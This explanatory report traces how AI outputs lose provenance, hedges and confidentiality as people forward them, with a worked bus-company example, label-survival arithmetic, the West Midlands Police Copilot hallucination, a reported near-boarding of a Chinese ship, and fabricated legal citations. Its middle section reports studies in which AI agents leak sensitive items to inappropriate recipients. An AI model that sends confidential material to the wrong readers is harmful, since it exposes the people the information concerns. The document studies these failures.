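# How AI Outputs Pass from Person to Person Before They Cause Harm

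## What a forwarding chain is and what is lost along it

A forwarding chain is the sequence of people an AI system's output passes through, from the person who asked for it to the person who acts on it. In an ordinary case, someone asks a chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in reply to a typed request, or prompt) for a summary and pastes it into an email. A manager copies part of the email into a briefing, and someone who never used the chatbot makes a decision based on the briefing. Each transfer from one person to the next is a hop, whether the sender forwards the text untouched, copies part of it, reformats it or retells it from memory.

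An output can therefore cause harm several people down the chain from whoever requested it. A reader may believe something false and act on it, or may receive something sensitive, quite possibly true, that they should not have seen. Both can happen in one chain, as in the following invented case.

### One summary, two hops

A personnel officer at a bus company is preparing for a return-to-work meeting with a driver who has been off sick. She pastes his medical letters into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot replies that his dizzy spells may be a side effect of a new blood-pressure drug, names the letter this comes from, and adds that none of the letters gives a doctor's opinion on whether he can drive. The officer pastes the first sentence into an email to the depot manager, under the heading "Background for Thursday, please keep to yourself". The manager, who is finishing a staffing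 briefing, adds one line to it: "Unfit to drive because of medication." A rota planner reads the briefing and takes the driver off the rota for six weeks, even though he is now fit to drive because his doctor changed the drug a week ago.

This chain has three people and two hops. The chatbot's reply to the officer does not count as a hop because the chatbot is the source of the output. The whole exchange concerns the driver, who is not part of the chain.

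By the time the line reaches the planner, five things have been lost. The first was the fact that a machine wrote the summary, which the officer did not mention. Provenance is the record of where a text came from and how it changed. Provenance loss is the point in a chain after which a recipient can no longer tell that the content came from an AI system. Here it happens at the first hop, and surveys suggest that this is common. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports a poll of 2,037 working US adults for the software vendor WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that over half of employees have done so. Both figures count people who have ever done it, so neither gives the rate per message.

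Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees an open question about good and bad practice when colleagues send them AI-supported work. Reading and checking the work before sending it came up in 63.6% of answers, but only 11.9% mentioned saying that AI was involved and how much. People who did not mention disclosure may still want it, though it was clearly not what they thought of first.

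Provenance loss is easy to confuse with "provenance opacity", the term Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) use in *The Fabricated Front* for when a worker cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind an AI-assisted document and so cannot answer for it. They found at least a potential instance in 45.1% of 1,250 interview transcripts. A language model coded the transcripts, and the two people who checked a sample applied this category somewhat more broadly than the model did. Provenance loss and provenance opacity can occur together. If the manager rang the personnel officer to ask how sure she was about the side effect, the officer might have no answer beyond what the chatbot had told her.

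The hedges and the source were lost in two steps. The officer cut the name of the letter and the sentence about the missing medical opinion, and the manager turned "may be a side effect" into a firm conclusion. Nobody lied; people often change each other's sentences this way, and language models do too when asked to reword a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

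Belem and colleagues also fed each model's paraphrase back to it, up to five times. Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came at the first rewrite, but changes in the radiology sentences built up. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Larger models were not consistently better on the medical sentences. When explicitly told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific sentences, but about 40% of those rewrites still changed the certainty. Belem and colleagues leave open how a chain of human rewriters would compare. A manager who asks a chatbot to shorten an email adds this kind of rewrite to the chain. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when AI systems pass a text among themselves. Names and places remain,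 while hedges and quotations disappear.

The request for confidentiality was lost because it was in the heading of the email and the manager copied from the body. The purpose was also lost. The officer wanted background for a conversation in which the driver could have explained about the new drug, but the planner used the information to decide who would work.

### Two harms

The driver has suffered both of the harms described above, and fixing one would not fix the other. If the briefing had accurately said that his medication might be making him dizzy, the planner would still have read his medical details. Likewise, a wrong figure can cause harm at the end of a chain even if everyone along it followed the confidentiality rules.

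The falsehood can also enter at different points in the chain. At the bus company, the chatbot's answer was sound and people made it false. The planner would have been helped if the hedge had survived. In other cases, a model may invent something at the start and every later person may copy it faithfully. There may then have been no hedge to preserve, and a reader's main reason to check the text would be knowing that a machine wrote it.

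### Judging a flow by its terms

The planner can be the wrong reader despite working for the same company as the officer and doing nothing improper to get the briefing. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2019) offers a way to explain why in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its setting, such as health care, education or friendship. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the terms on which the information passes, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "required by law". A congregant who confesses to a priest loses no privacy, but the priest breaches it by repeating the same words to a third party.

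Approval of one hop in a chain therefore does not carry over to the next. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which studies AI companies that refer users' conversations to the authorities, argues that changing even one of the five elements creates a different flow, so its justification must be assessed again. The paper analyzes the referral stage by stage, and the bus company's case can be analyzed the same way, with the driver as the subject throughout.

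| Flow | Sender → recipient | Type of information | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Doctor → personnel officer | Medical letters | With the driver's consent, to plan his return |
| Prompt | Officer → company running the chatbot | The same letters | That company's terms of service |
| Email (hop 1) | Officer → depot manager | Possible side effect of a drug | In confidence, for Thursday's meeting |
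| Briefing (hop 2) | Manager → rota planner | Verdict on fitness, with medical reason | None stated |

The email looks defensible because the manager will run the meeting. The briefing does not, because it goes to a new recipient, presents a possibility as a verdict, and leaves out the terms attached to the information. The prompt is also questionable, even though it isn't a hop in the chain, because it sent a man's medical letters to an outside company without his agreement.

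Nissenbaum presumes that a flow of information is wrong if it breaks a norm, but an argument can overturn that presumption. Whoever makes the argument has to weigh the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Passenger safety is a serious interest and might justify telling the planner something. But a planner only needs to know when a driver is available, not why, so "not available until further notice" would have worked just as well for the rota. On the purposes of the setting, Nissenbaum observes that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away. Drivers who learn that medical letters end up in staffing briefings have the same motive to hide dizzy spells, which a bus company needs to know about.

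Contextual integrity has limits that matter here. Nissenbaum built it for personal information, so it doesn't cover a leaked bid price or patrol plan, which may have no human subject. Contracts and classification rules govern those. Some flows also have no settled norm. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) accepts that there is no determinate answer to whether some flows are appropriate, and few workplaces have settled customs for a chatbot's summary of somebody's medical letters. Lost purpose is also hard to fit into the theory's five elements. Nissenbaum reports a collaborator's proposal to add a sixth, the use to which the recipient puts the information, and says she is increasingly persuaded. Finally, the theory doesn't test whether information is true, so a false summary meets its requirements if it goes only to the proper reader on the proper terms.

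Researchers have begun to apply the five elements to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as searching a mailbox and sending a reply. An agent can make the bus manager's mistake on its own. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) calls it "recipient misalignment" when an agent sends content to someone for whom it is inappropriate. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to pass on some of the material it found and hold back the rest. Depending on the model, the agent leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and did so more often when reporting to superiors than when writing to staff. The model that leaked least also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

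Before either test appeared, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) had criticized this kind of method in *Position*, arguing that work on language models borrows Nissenbaum's vocabulary without her basic tenets. Fu and colleagues do specify the sender, recipient and task for each case, but they then sort every item as either essential or sensitive, which is a coarser division than the theory makes.

### What the safeguards try to keep or stop

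Five kinds of safeguard recur in the evidence on forwarding.

- An AI label is a visible notice that tries to keep the fact of AI involvement in front of every reader.
- Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to a file, tries to preserve a checkable history of where the file came from and what happened to it.
- A watermark, a hidden pattern in the words or pixels themselves, tries to keep AI origin detectable by software after any attached record has gone.
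- A recipient-specific mark, a small difference in each person's copy of a document, tries to preserve the link between a leaked copy and the person who received it.
- Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects messages and files and tries to stop sensitive content from leaving its permitted place.

None of these tools is built to preserve a qualifier such as "may", or the purpose of a text, as the text is passed on. Knowing where content came from also does not show that it is correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, adds that a genuine item can mislead when someone takes it out of context. NIST divides the life of AI-made content into creation, publication and consumption, and says that most of the measures it surveys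 address creation and consumption, whereas forwarding happens between the two.

### How fast a label disappears

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why a small loss at each hop matters. Suppose the person who prompted the model, and everyone who later receives the output, passes it on to 1.5 people on average. This average is the branching number. Suppose also that an AI label survives each hop with probability 0.8. The $k$th hop then reaches $1.5^k$ new readers on average, and each sees the label with probability $0.8^k$.

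| Hop | New readers | Chance the label survives | Readers who see it | Readers who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.51 | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.41 | 2.07 | 2.99 |
| Total | 12.19 | | 6.44 | 5.75 |

If each person forwards an output to 1.5 others on average and its label survives each hop with probability 0.8, the label survives four hops with probability 0.41. By then the output has reached roughly 12 people, and about 47% of them saw no label. In a single line of people, that share would be 41%. Branching raises it because most of the readers are then at the later hops, where fewer copies still have the label. The number of people who receive a labelled copy still grows from each hop to the next, by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the chance of the label surviving a hop fell below two thirds, that factor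 would drop below 1, and labelled copies would dwindle while unlabelled ones kept spreading.

The calculation assumes that each hop affects the label independently, that nobody restores a lost label, that people forward labelled and unlabelled copies equally often, and that no one receives the text twice.

Hops differ in how likely they are to preserve a label. Forwarding a whole email keeps any notice in it, while retyping one line drops the notice. The share of readers who miss the label depends heavily on where the loss occurs. If all of it occurred at the first hop, with the label surviving that hop with probability 0.41 and every later hop for certain, a reader at hop four would have the same chance of seeing the label as before, but 59% of all readers would miss it instead of 47%. If all of it occurred at the last hop, only about 25% would miss it. The survey answers about passing off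 AI work as one's own suggest that the loss comes early, which leaves more readers without the label.

People in the same office also tend to share habits. If the personnel officer does not mention chatbots, the manager probably does not either. Suppose half of all chains run through workplaces that always keep the label and half through workplaces where it survives each hop with probability 0.6. The average per hop is still 0.8, but the average survival after four hops is 0.56, compared with 0.41 if every workplace had the same 0.8 rate. In the careless workplaces, only 13% of labels survive four hops.

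Readers can sometimes tell that a text came from AI even when nobody has told them. Some of the employees whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed said they recognise AI text by its stock phrasing and formatting, including long dashes, and trust it less when they do. But this is guesswork. *Who Wrote This?* warns that human prose may resemble a model's output, and that people may revise AI text until it reads like ordinary human writing. Readers also need some of the original wording to make the guess, and the rota planner had only six words, all of them the manager's.

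## How false AI text moved through a police force and a military command

Few forwarding chains leave enough of a record for an outsider to trace them from person to person, but two cases from 2025 and 2026 come close. In the first, a British police force gave a council panel a report that mentioned a football match that never took place. In the second, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The evidence for the police case is far stronger. An inspector and a committee of MPs both had documents, recordings and witnesses to work from, while the ship case depends on CNN's four unnamed sources.

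### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the city council on safety at large events, advised that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. Bans on away supporters are rare, and the prime minister publicly called this one wrong. The group scheduled a review of its advice for 24 October, and its chair asked West Midlands Police for a written account of the intelligence behind the force's risk assessment.

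In that report the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but there was no such match. The home secretary had asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the force's evidence. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one witness from the force traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning something the model had made up.

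The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates alleged police misconduct, later reported an allegation that a staff member who researched the match took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings (IOPC, 2026). The "silver commander", the officer in charge of tactics for the event, wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force appears to have approved it. The force then gave it to the advisory group. The inaccurate information therefore took two or three hops from the person who used Copilot to the advisory group, depending on whether the officers who approved the report read the line containing it.

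After the panel, the report's errors may also have reached the public. One officer told Cooke that the force had drawn its key media messages from the report, and Cooke blames the report's unnoticed errors for misleading public statements. But the report can't explain everything the force said in public, because the force's press release of 16 October, which justified the ban by pointing to earlier violence in Amsterdam, came out eight days before the group considered the report. Cooke also gives no example of the force telling journalists about the West Ham match.

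### What the panel had heard before it advised the ban

The dates rule out the simple explanation that an invented match got the supporters banned, although the IOPC's update describes the 24 October report as having "underpinned" the decision. Cooke reviewed recordings of the two oral briefings that came before the advice, as well as the force's written communications. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs, adds what the committee later learned about the use of AI.

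| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the group | Accuracy | AI material identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | Sound, apart from one discrepancy about burned flags | None |
| 10 October | Letter to the chair | Several false or one-sided statements about Amsterdam | Some of the Amsterdam material |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, after which the group advised the ban | Did not repeat the letter's errors | None |
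| 24 October | Written report | Repeated the letter's errors and added more | The West Ham match and some of the Amsterdam claims |

The group therefore learned of the invented match only after it had given its advice. At most, the match could have helped keep the ban in place when the group met again, but neither Cooke nor the committee finds that it did.

The Amsterdam claims are harder to dismiss as an influence on the ban. Violence had broken out around Maccabi's match against Ajax there in November 2024. A peer review by the UK Football Policing Unit called the force's assessment of those events the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. Until then the police had planned for Maccabi supporters to attend. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. On 9 October the chair had written to ask for a clearer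 rationale, and the committee found that the force's letter of 10 October already contained material from an AI search. So at least one member of the group had read AI-derived claims about Amsterdam six days before the group advised the ban, although the police did not repeat the letter's errors aloud on the day of that decision.

Outsiders cannot tell exactly which claims came from Copilot, because the committee's evidence is confidential. The committee lists several questionable statements in the letter, including the deployment of 2,000 Dutch officers, people being thrown into the river, and disorder aimed at Muslim communities. The number of officers may have had a human source, since Dutch police commanders gave roughly that figure, according to the force's own records.

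Cooke also says that the errors would "of course" have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend, even if nobody mentioned them at the meeting. This is plausible for the claims in the letter. It is less plausible for the errors that first appeared in the later report, because Cooke gives no date for the search that produced the West Ham match, and that search may have come after the commanders' decision.

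The police based their recommendation on more than Amsterdam. The force had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and in the recording of the 16 October meeting, the group weighs a range of risks. The group might have advised a ban without any of the AI material. The reconstruction supports only the conclusion that false AI text reached the chair before the decision and the whole group after it.

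### The checks that failed

The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it. Police forces have intelligence specialists for this. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the "bronze" commander for intelligence, the officer who ran that function in the operation, took no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

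Checking a fixture list would have exposed the West Ham error in a minute or so. The force already had the information to correct some of the Amsterdam claims. In the report, the police described Maccabi supporters "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, record that one Maccabi supporter went into a canal. Dutch police told Cooke that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. It isn't clear whether Copilot or a person introduced the error.

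Cooke's explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Officers had come to see Maccabi's supporters as the main danger, so they did not question claims that made the supporters look more dangerous. The committee agrees, though it finds it hard to say exactly why the false account took hold. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malice caused it, and he attributes the unbalanced public statements to carelessness. The timing probably made the bias worse, because by 24 October the police were defending a recommendation that the group had already accepted and the government had criticized. Anyone searching for evidence to support that recommendation had little reason to check a helpful result closely.

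The same report also contains a serious error with no known connection to AI. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the true number was 1,200, and that the 5,000 officers they mentioned in their briefing related to a different match, in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". Nobody could establish what the Dutch had said, because the meeting was not recorded and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. A rule requiring staff to mark AI material would not have caught this error, though it would have caught the West Ham match.

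Readers outside the force did not check the police account either. The committee criticized the advisory group for failing to challenge it, even though events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. It accepted that members would have been reluctant to second-guess a partner organization. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. Yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

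Officers also stated the claims with more certainty as they repeated them. The 24 October report described 500 to 600 supporters "apparently intentionally" targeting Muslim communities. Four weeks later, an assistant chief constable wrote in a letter to the committee that the supporters had "deliberately targeted" those communities.

### A false answer about where the text came from

When MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the invented match on 1 December, he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. He told Cooke's inspectors that the force had used no AI tools to prepare the report. On 6 January 2026 he told MPs that the force did not use AI at all and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later, 80 days after the group considered the report, he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot.

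The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Later evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that nobody had told him about it at first. He said he had honestly believed his answers, which were based on advice. But others in the force knew about the AI search by 6 January, and the committee thought he should have questioned the evidence himself after MPs first asked about AI in December.

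Asking where information came from does not always recover lost provenance. The MPs twice asked the right question of the most senior person available, but he had not done the search himself and had to rely on what others told him. The false denial passed up the force much as the false match had, and the chief constable then gave it to the MPs with the authority of his office.

The IOPC opened an investigation in January 2026. By its update of 26 August it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It saw an indication of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, the staff member, and a senior officer who had a leading role in compiling the report. It is investigating the other two, both senior officers, for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer, and it stresses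 that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

### One report, two kinds of harm

The report also contained sensitive intelligence that, according to Cooke, the force should have redacted before giving the report to the advisory group. The police had some warning that it might be leaked, because some members had said at the 16 October meeting that they believed someone had leaked the group's impending decision to the media. Someone then leaked the report too.

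Nothing in Cooke's account suggests that the sensitive passages came from Copilot. The two harms involved the same document and readers but had different origins. They may still have had a common cause, because an intelligence specialist reading the draft could have questioned the match and also marked the passages to remove. Cooke connects the bypassed intelligence structure only with the failure to validate the material, so the link with redaction is an inference. The IOPC is separately examining whether the officer who led the work on the report failed to handle the intelligence properly.

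The leak exposed secret material to the wrong readers, but it also helped correct the record by bringing false claims to people who could refute them. *The Sunday Times* obtained a document that Cooke believes was this report, asked the Dutch police about it, and published their objections on 23 November. Stricter control of the document would have protected the intelligence, but it might have left the account of Amsterdam unchallenged for longer. An organization that restricts who can read a report therefore needs someone among its readers who is able and willing to dispute it.

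### A chatbot's answer in the form of an intelligence report

The second case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes an episode from that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a summary on a shipping news site, sets out the steps in CNN's account.

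An analyst working for a US special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Its output described the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

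According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding.

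None of this has official confirmation. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot check even the central error. The same source judged that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive gave a more cautious estimate, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

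Several outlets retold CNN's story, and at least one changed it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report. In CNN's paragraphs, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, the analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials "dug deeper" into it. The Jerusalem Post also attributes the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", which would mean that all four people described the preparations. In CNN's wording only three did, since one person described both the boarding party and the aircraft. Both changes are small, but the first credits the analyst with a discovery that officials made by checking the analyst's report, and the second makes the evidence look broader than it is.

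### How an official format hides where text came from

The analyst's second use of AI, which reformatted the chatbot's conclusion to look like any other intelligence report, probably misled readers more than the first. A commander who saw the original answer on a screen would have known it came from a chatbot. Schuler writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the analysis look like a conventional product. That caution is right, because CNN's sources do not include a commander explaining why he or she believed it.

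There is still good reason to expect official formats to have this effect. Readers learn to trust a format because of the work that usually goes into a document before it is formatted. Suppose analysts write 100 drafts and colleagues check 80 of them. When formatting takes effort, analysts format 76 of the checked drafts and only 2 of the unchecked ones, so a reader who sees the standard format can be 97% confident that someone has checked the text. If AI makes formatting so easy that analysts format all 100, that confidence should drop to 80%, the same as if the reader ignored the format. The number of unchecked drafts that reach readers in official form rises from 2 to 20, and readers who formed their habits earlier will go on trusting them.

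Reformatting into a report template also removes the stock phrases and layout that might have led a reader to suspect AI writing.

West Midlands Police got a similar result, although no one has established that the force used AI for the formatting. Its report combined Dutch police information, official documents, the force's own intelligence and search results. A reader could see that the police had written it but could not tell which source supported which sentence. Even *The Sunday Times* had difficulty with this when it reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report. Cooke found that unsurprising, because only some of the material had come from the meeting with them. When a document mixes search results with real intelligence, a label on the whole document does not help much, because the reader needs to know the source of each claim.

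### Where the two chains differ

| | West Midlands Police | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| False AI content | A football match and some claims about Amsterdam | The ship's cargo |
| Where readers lost the origin | Between the search and the written report | When the analyst circulated the formatted report |
| What made the text look checked | Police authorship, senior approval and the real intelligence around it | The standard format of an intelligence report |
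| Who challenged it | A newspaper, MPs and inspectors | Officials within the military |
| When | About a month after the report, and after the football match | Just before the planned boarding |
| What had already happened | The ban had taken effect | Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was preparing |

In both cases, the fact that the text came from AI was lost at or near the first handoff. In the ship case, this happened when the analyst circulated a report that looked like any other. The police case is less certain. The officer who compiled the report may not have known about the AI search, or may have known and left it out. The IOPC's published allegations against that officer concern accuracy, impartiality and the handling of intelligence, and do not establish whether the officer knew.

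The checks differed most in what people looked at. The advisory group met a second time to reconsider its advice, but it relied on a new document from the same police force. The military officials examined the intelligence and the method used to produce the report. Someone who rereads a well-presented report will catch an internal contradiction, but has little chance of catching an invented match or a misidentified cargo without consulting something outside the report.

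These cases do not show that the military has better safeguards. CNN does not explain why officials looked again, so the check may have been a routine step before any boarding, or one person may have happened to have doubts. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, but CNN found that different parts of the military use different tools and procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but estimating how often they occur would require a collection of cases.

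The officials also had the advantage that a boarding happens at a definite moment, so they could stop it if they found the error at any time before then. The advisory group's decision took effect more gradually. Supporters, politicians and the police began to act on the ban once the group announced it, and correcting the error would then have meant reversing a decision that many people had already defended in public.

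### What a reconstructed case can establish

A reconstruction with dated records can disprove a causal story. Without the recordings of the October meetings, the obvious account of the police case would have been that Copilot invented a match and the supporters lost their tickets because of it. Such a reconstruction can also identify a route that safeguard designers might not have considered, such as using AI again to format an earlier AI answer, or a chief constable's sincere but false denial.

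These cases are weak evidence of what would have happened if readers had known that the text came from AI. The West Midlands report had false claims from people as well as from Copilot, and the officers who wrote it were inclined to believe both. If they had been told that one sentence came from an AI search, they might have checked it, or they might have kept it because it agreed with everything else. In the ship case, officials discovered the AI involvement and the wrong cargo in the same review, and it is unclear from CNN's report whether the first discovery led to the second. Measuring the effect of knowing that a text came from AI requires an experiment in which only some readers are told.

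The quality of a reconstruction also depends on what people wrote down and are willing to say. Cooke had about 200 documents and 20 interviews, but could not establish what Dutch police had told the force on 1 October. He described his views as preliminary and said he was acting as an inspector, not as an investigator of individual conduct. Some of his witnesses had careers at stake. CNN's sources may have had their own reasons for talking, and nobody outside CNN can assess them. Other news outlets' coverage of the ship story does not make it more reliable, because they all relied on the same CNN report.

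Finally, the cases that come to light are not representative. An error causes no scandal if nobody notices it, or if the first reader notices that a match never happened and deletes the sentence, which usually leaves no record. The cases that outsiders can reconstruct are those in which a false text travelled far enough to matter and somebody then discovered that it was false, so they cannot show how far a typical AI error travels. Errors that are easy to prove are also overrepresented. Anyone can confirm that West Ham did not play Maccabi Tel Aviv on a particular date, but a summary that somewhat overstates a risk could pass through the same offices and leave nothing for an inspector to find.

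## Collections of cases from courts, governments and newspapers

Invented legal citations are the AI error best documented in public records. A lawyer, or someone representing themselves, asks a chatbot for earlier judgments that support an argument. The chatbot supplies a plausible case name with a volume and page number, but no court ever decided such a case. The user cites it in a court filing. If the judge notices and says so in a written decision, that decision becomes a dated record that anyone can find and count.

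### Counting court decisions

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

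Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he makes at his own discretion. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, and counted the entries by country and filer. The United States had 1,492 (68%). Of the US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The split by country partly reflects how easily outsiders can read court papers, which Charlotin told Robert is why his US coverage is strong.

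National trackers use other units. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases. An analysis in Law360 Canada found at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026.

Most of the US entries describe very short chains. A person without a lawyer asks a chatbot and files the answer, so the text passes through only one person before it reaches the judge. Even then, the AI tool is often unknown. In 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". An invented citation is strong evidence of AI use, but the record in these cases does not show which program produced it.

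The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives totals of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, but some of it may be due to delays in finding decisions. His database held 1,522 cases at the end of May, and he added 812 in the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 640 of the decisions date from June or later, so roughly 170 of the additions must have been older decisions that he found late. The totals for the most recent quarters will probably rise in the same way as he finds more decisions.

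People also disagree about what the totals mean. Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, because there are not that many cases "all things considered". The Canadian analysts found far fewer cases but called the problem systemic. The counts can't resolve this disagreement, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many invented cases pass unnoticed.

### When a judge adopts the error

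When a court filing contains a fake citation, the opposing side has good reason to check it. Once a judge repeats the citation in an order, it carries the court's authority, and removing it may take an appeal. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes how this happened in Georgia.

Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before using service by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, replied with seven citations, none of which appear to exist. Two of them then appeared in the order denying Shahid's request. Lynch appears to have drafted that order too. The trial judge signed it in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a post on the legal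 blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that lawyers commonly draft orders for judges in many state courts. This was the first case known to the blog in which a court pointed out that a judge had included an apparently nonexistent citation.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases. Lynch's reply ignored the point and cited 15 more cases, of which seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. On 30 June 2025, about 13 months after the trial judge signed the order, the Court of Appeals vacated it, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. The appeal judges did not determine who put the two fictitious cases into the order and could only infer that AI was involved.

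Once the error was in the order, it had some legal protection. Appeal judges normally presume that a trial court followed the law, and the husband argued that they could not review the trial judge's factual findings because Shahid had supplied no transcript of the hearing. She overcame the presumption by showing that neither case cited in the order existed, but a subtler error, such as a misreading of a real case, might have survived the appeal.

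Georgia's appeal judges faced the problem again a year later. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, in which the plaintiffs' attorney had drafted the trial court's order. Berman also mentions an earlier case in which a litigant forfeited the complaint that a court had relied on fictional authorities, so someone who notices such an error must also object to it properly.

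Charlotin's database contains at least one similar case from California, *H.C. v. Contreras*, in which an appeal court reversed the judgment on 28 May 2026. The entry lists the party using AI as "Lawyer, Judge", which shows that both were involved but not whether one copied from the other.

### Errors that began in judges' offices

Two federal judges issued orders in 2025 containing errors that did not come from any lawyer. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had caused the errors, and they answered in October through the courts' administrative office.

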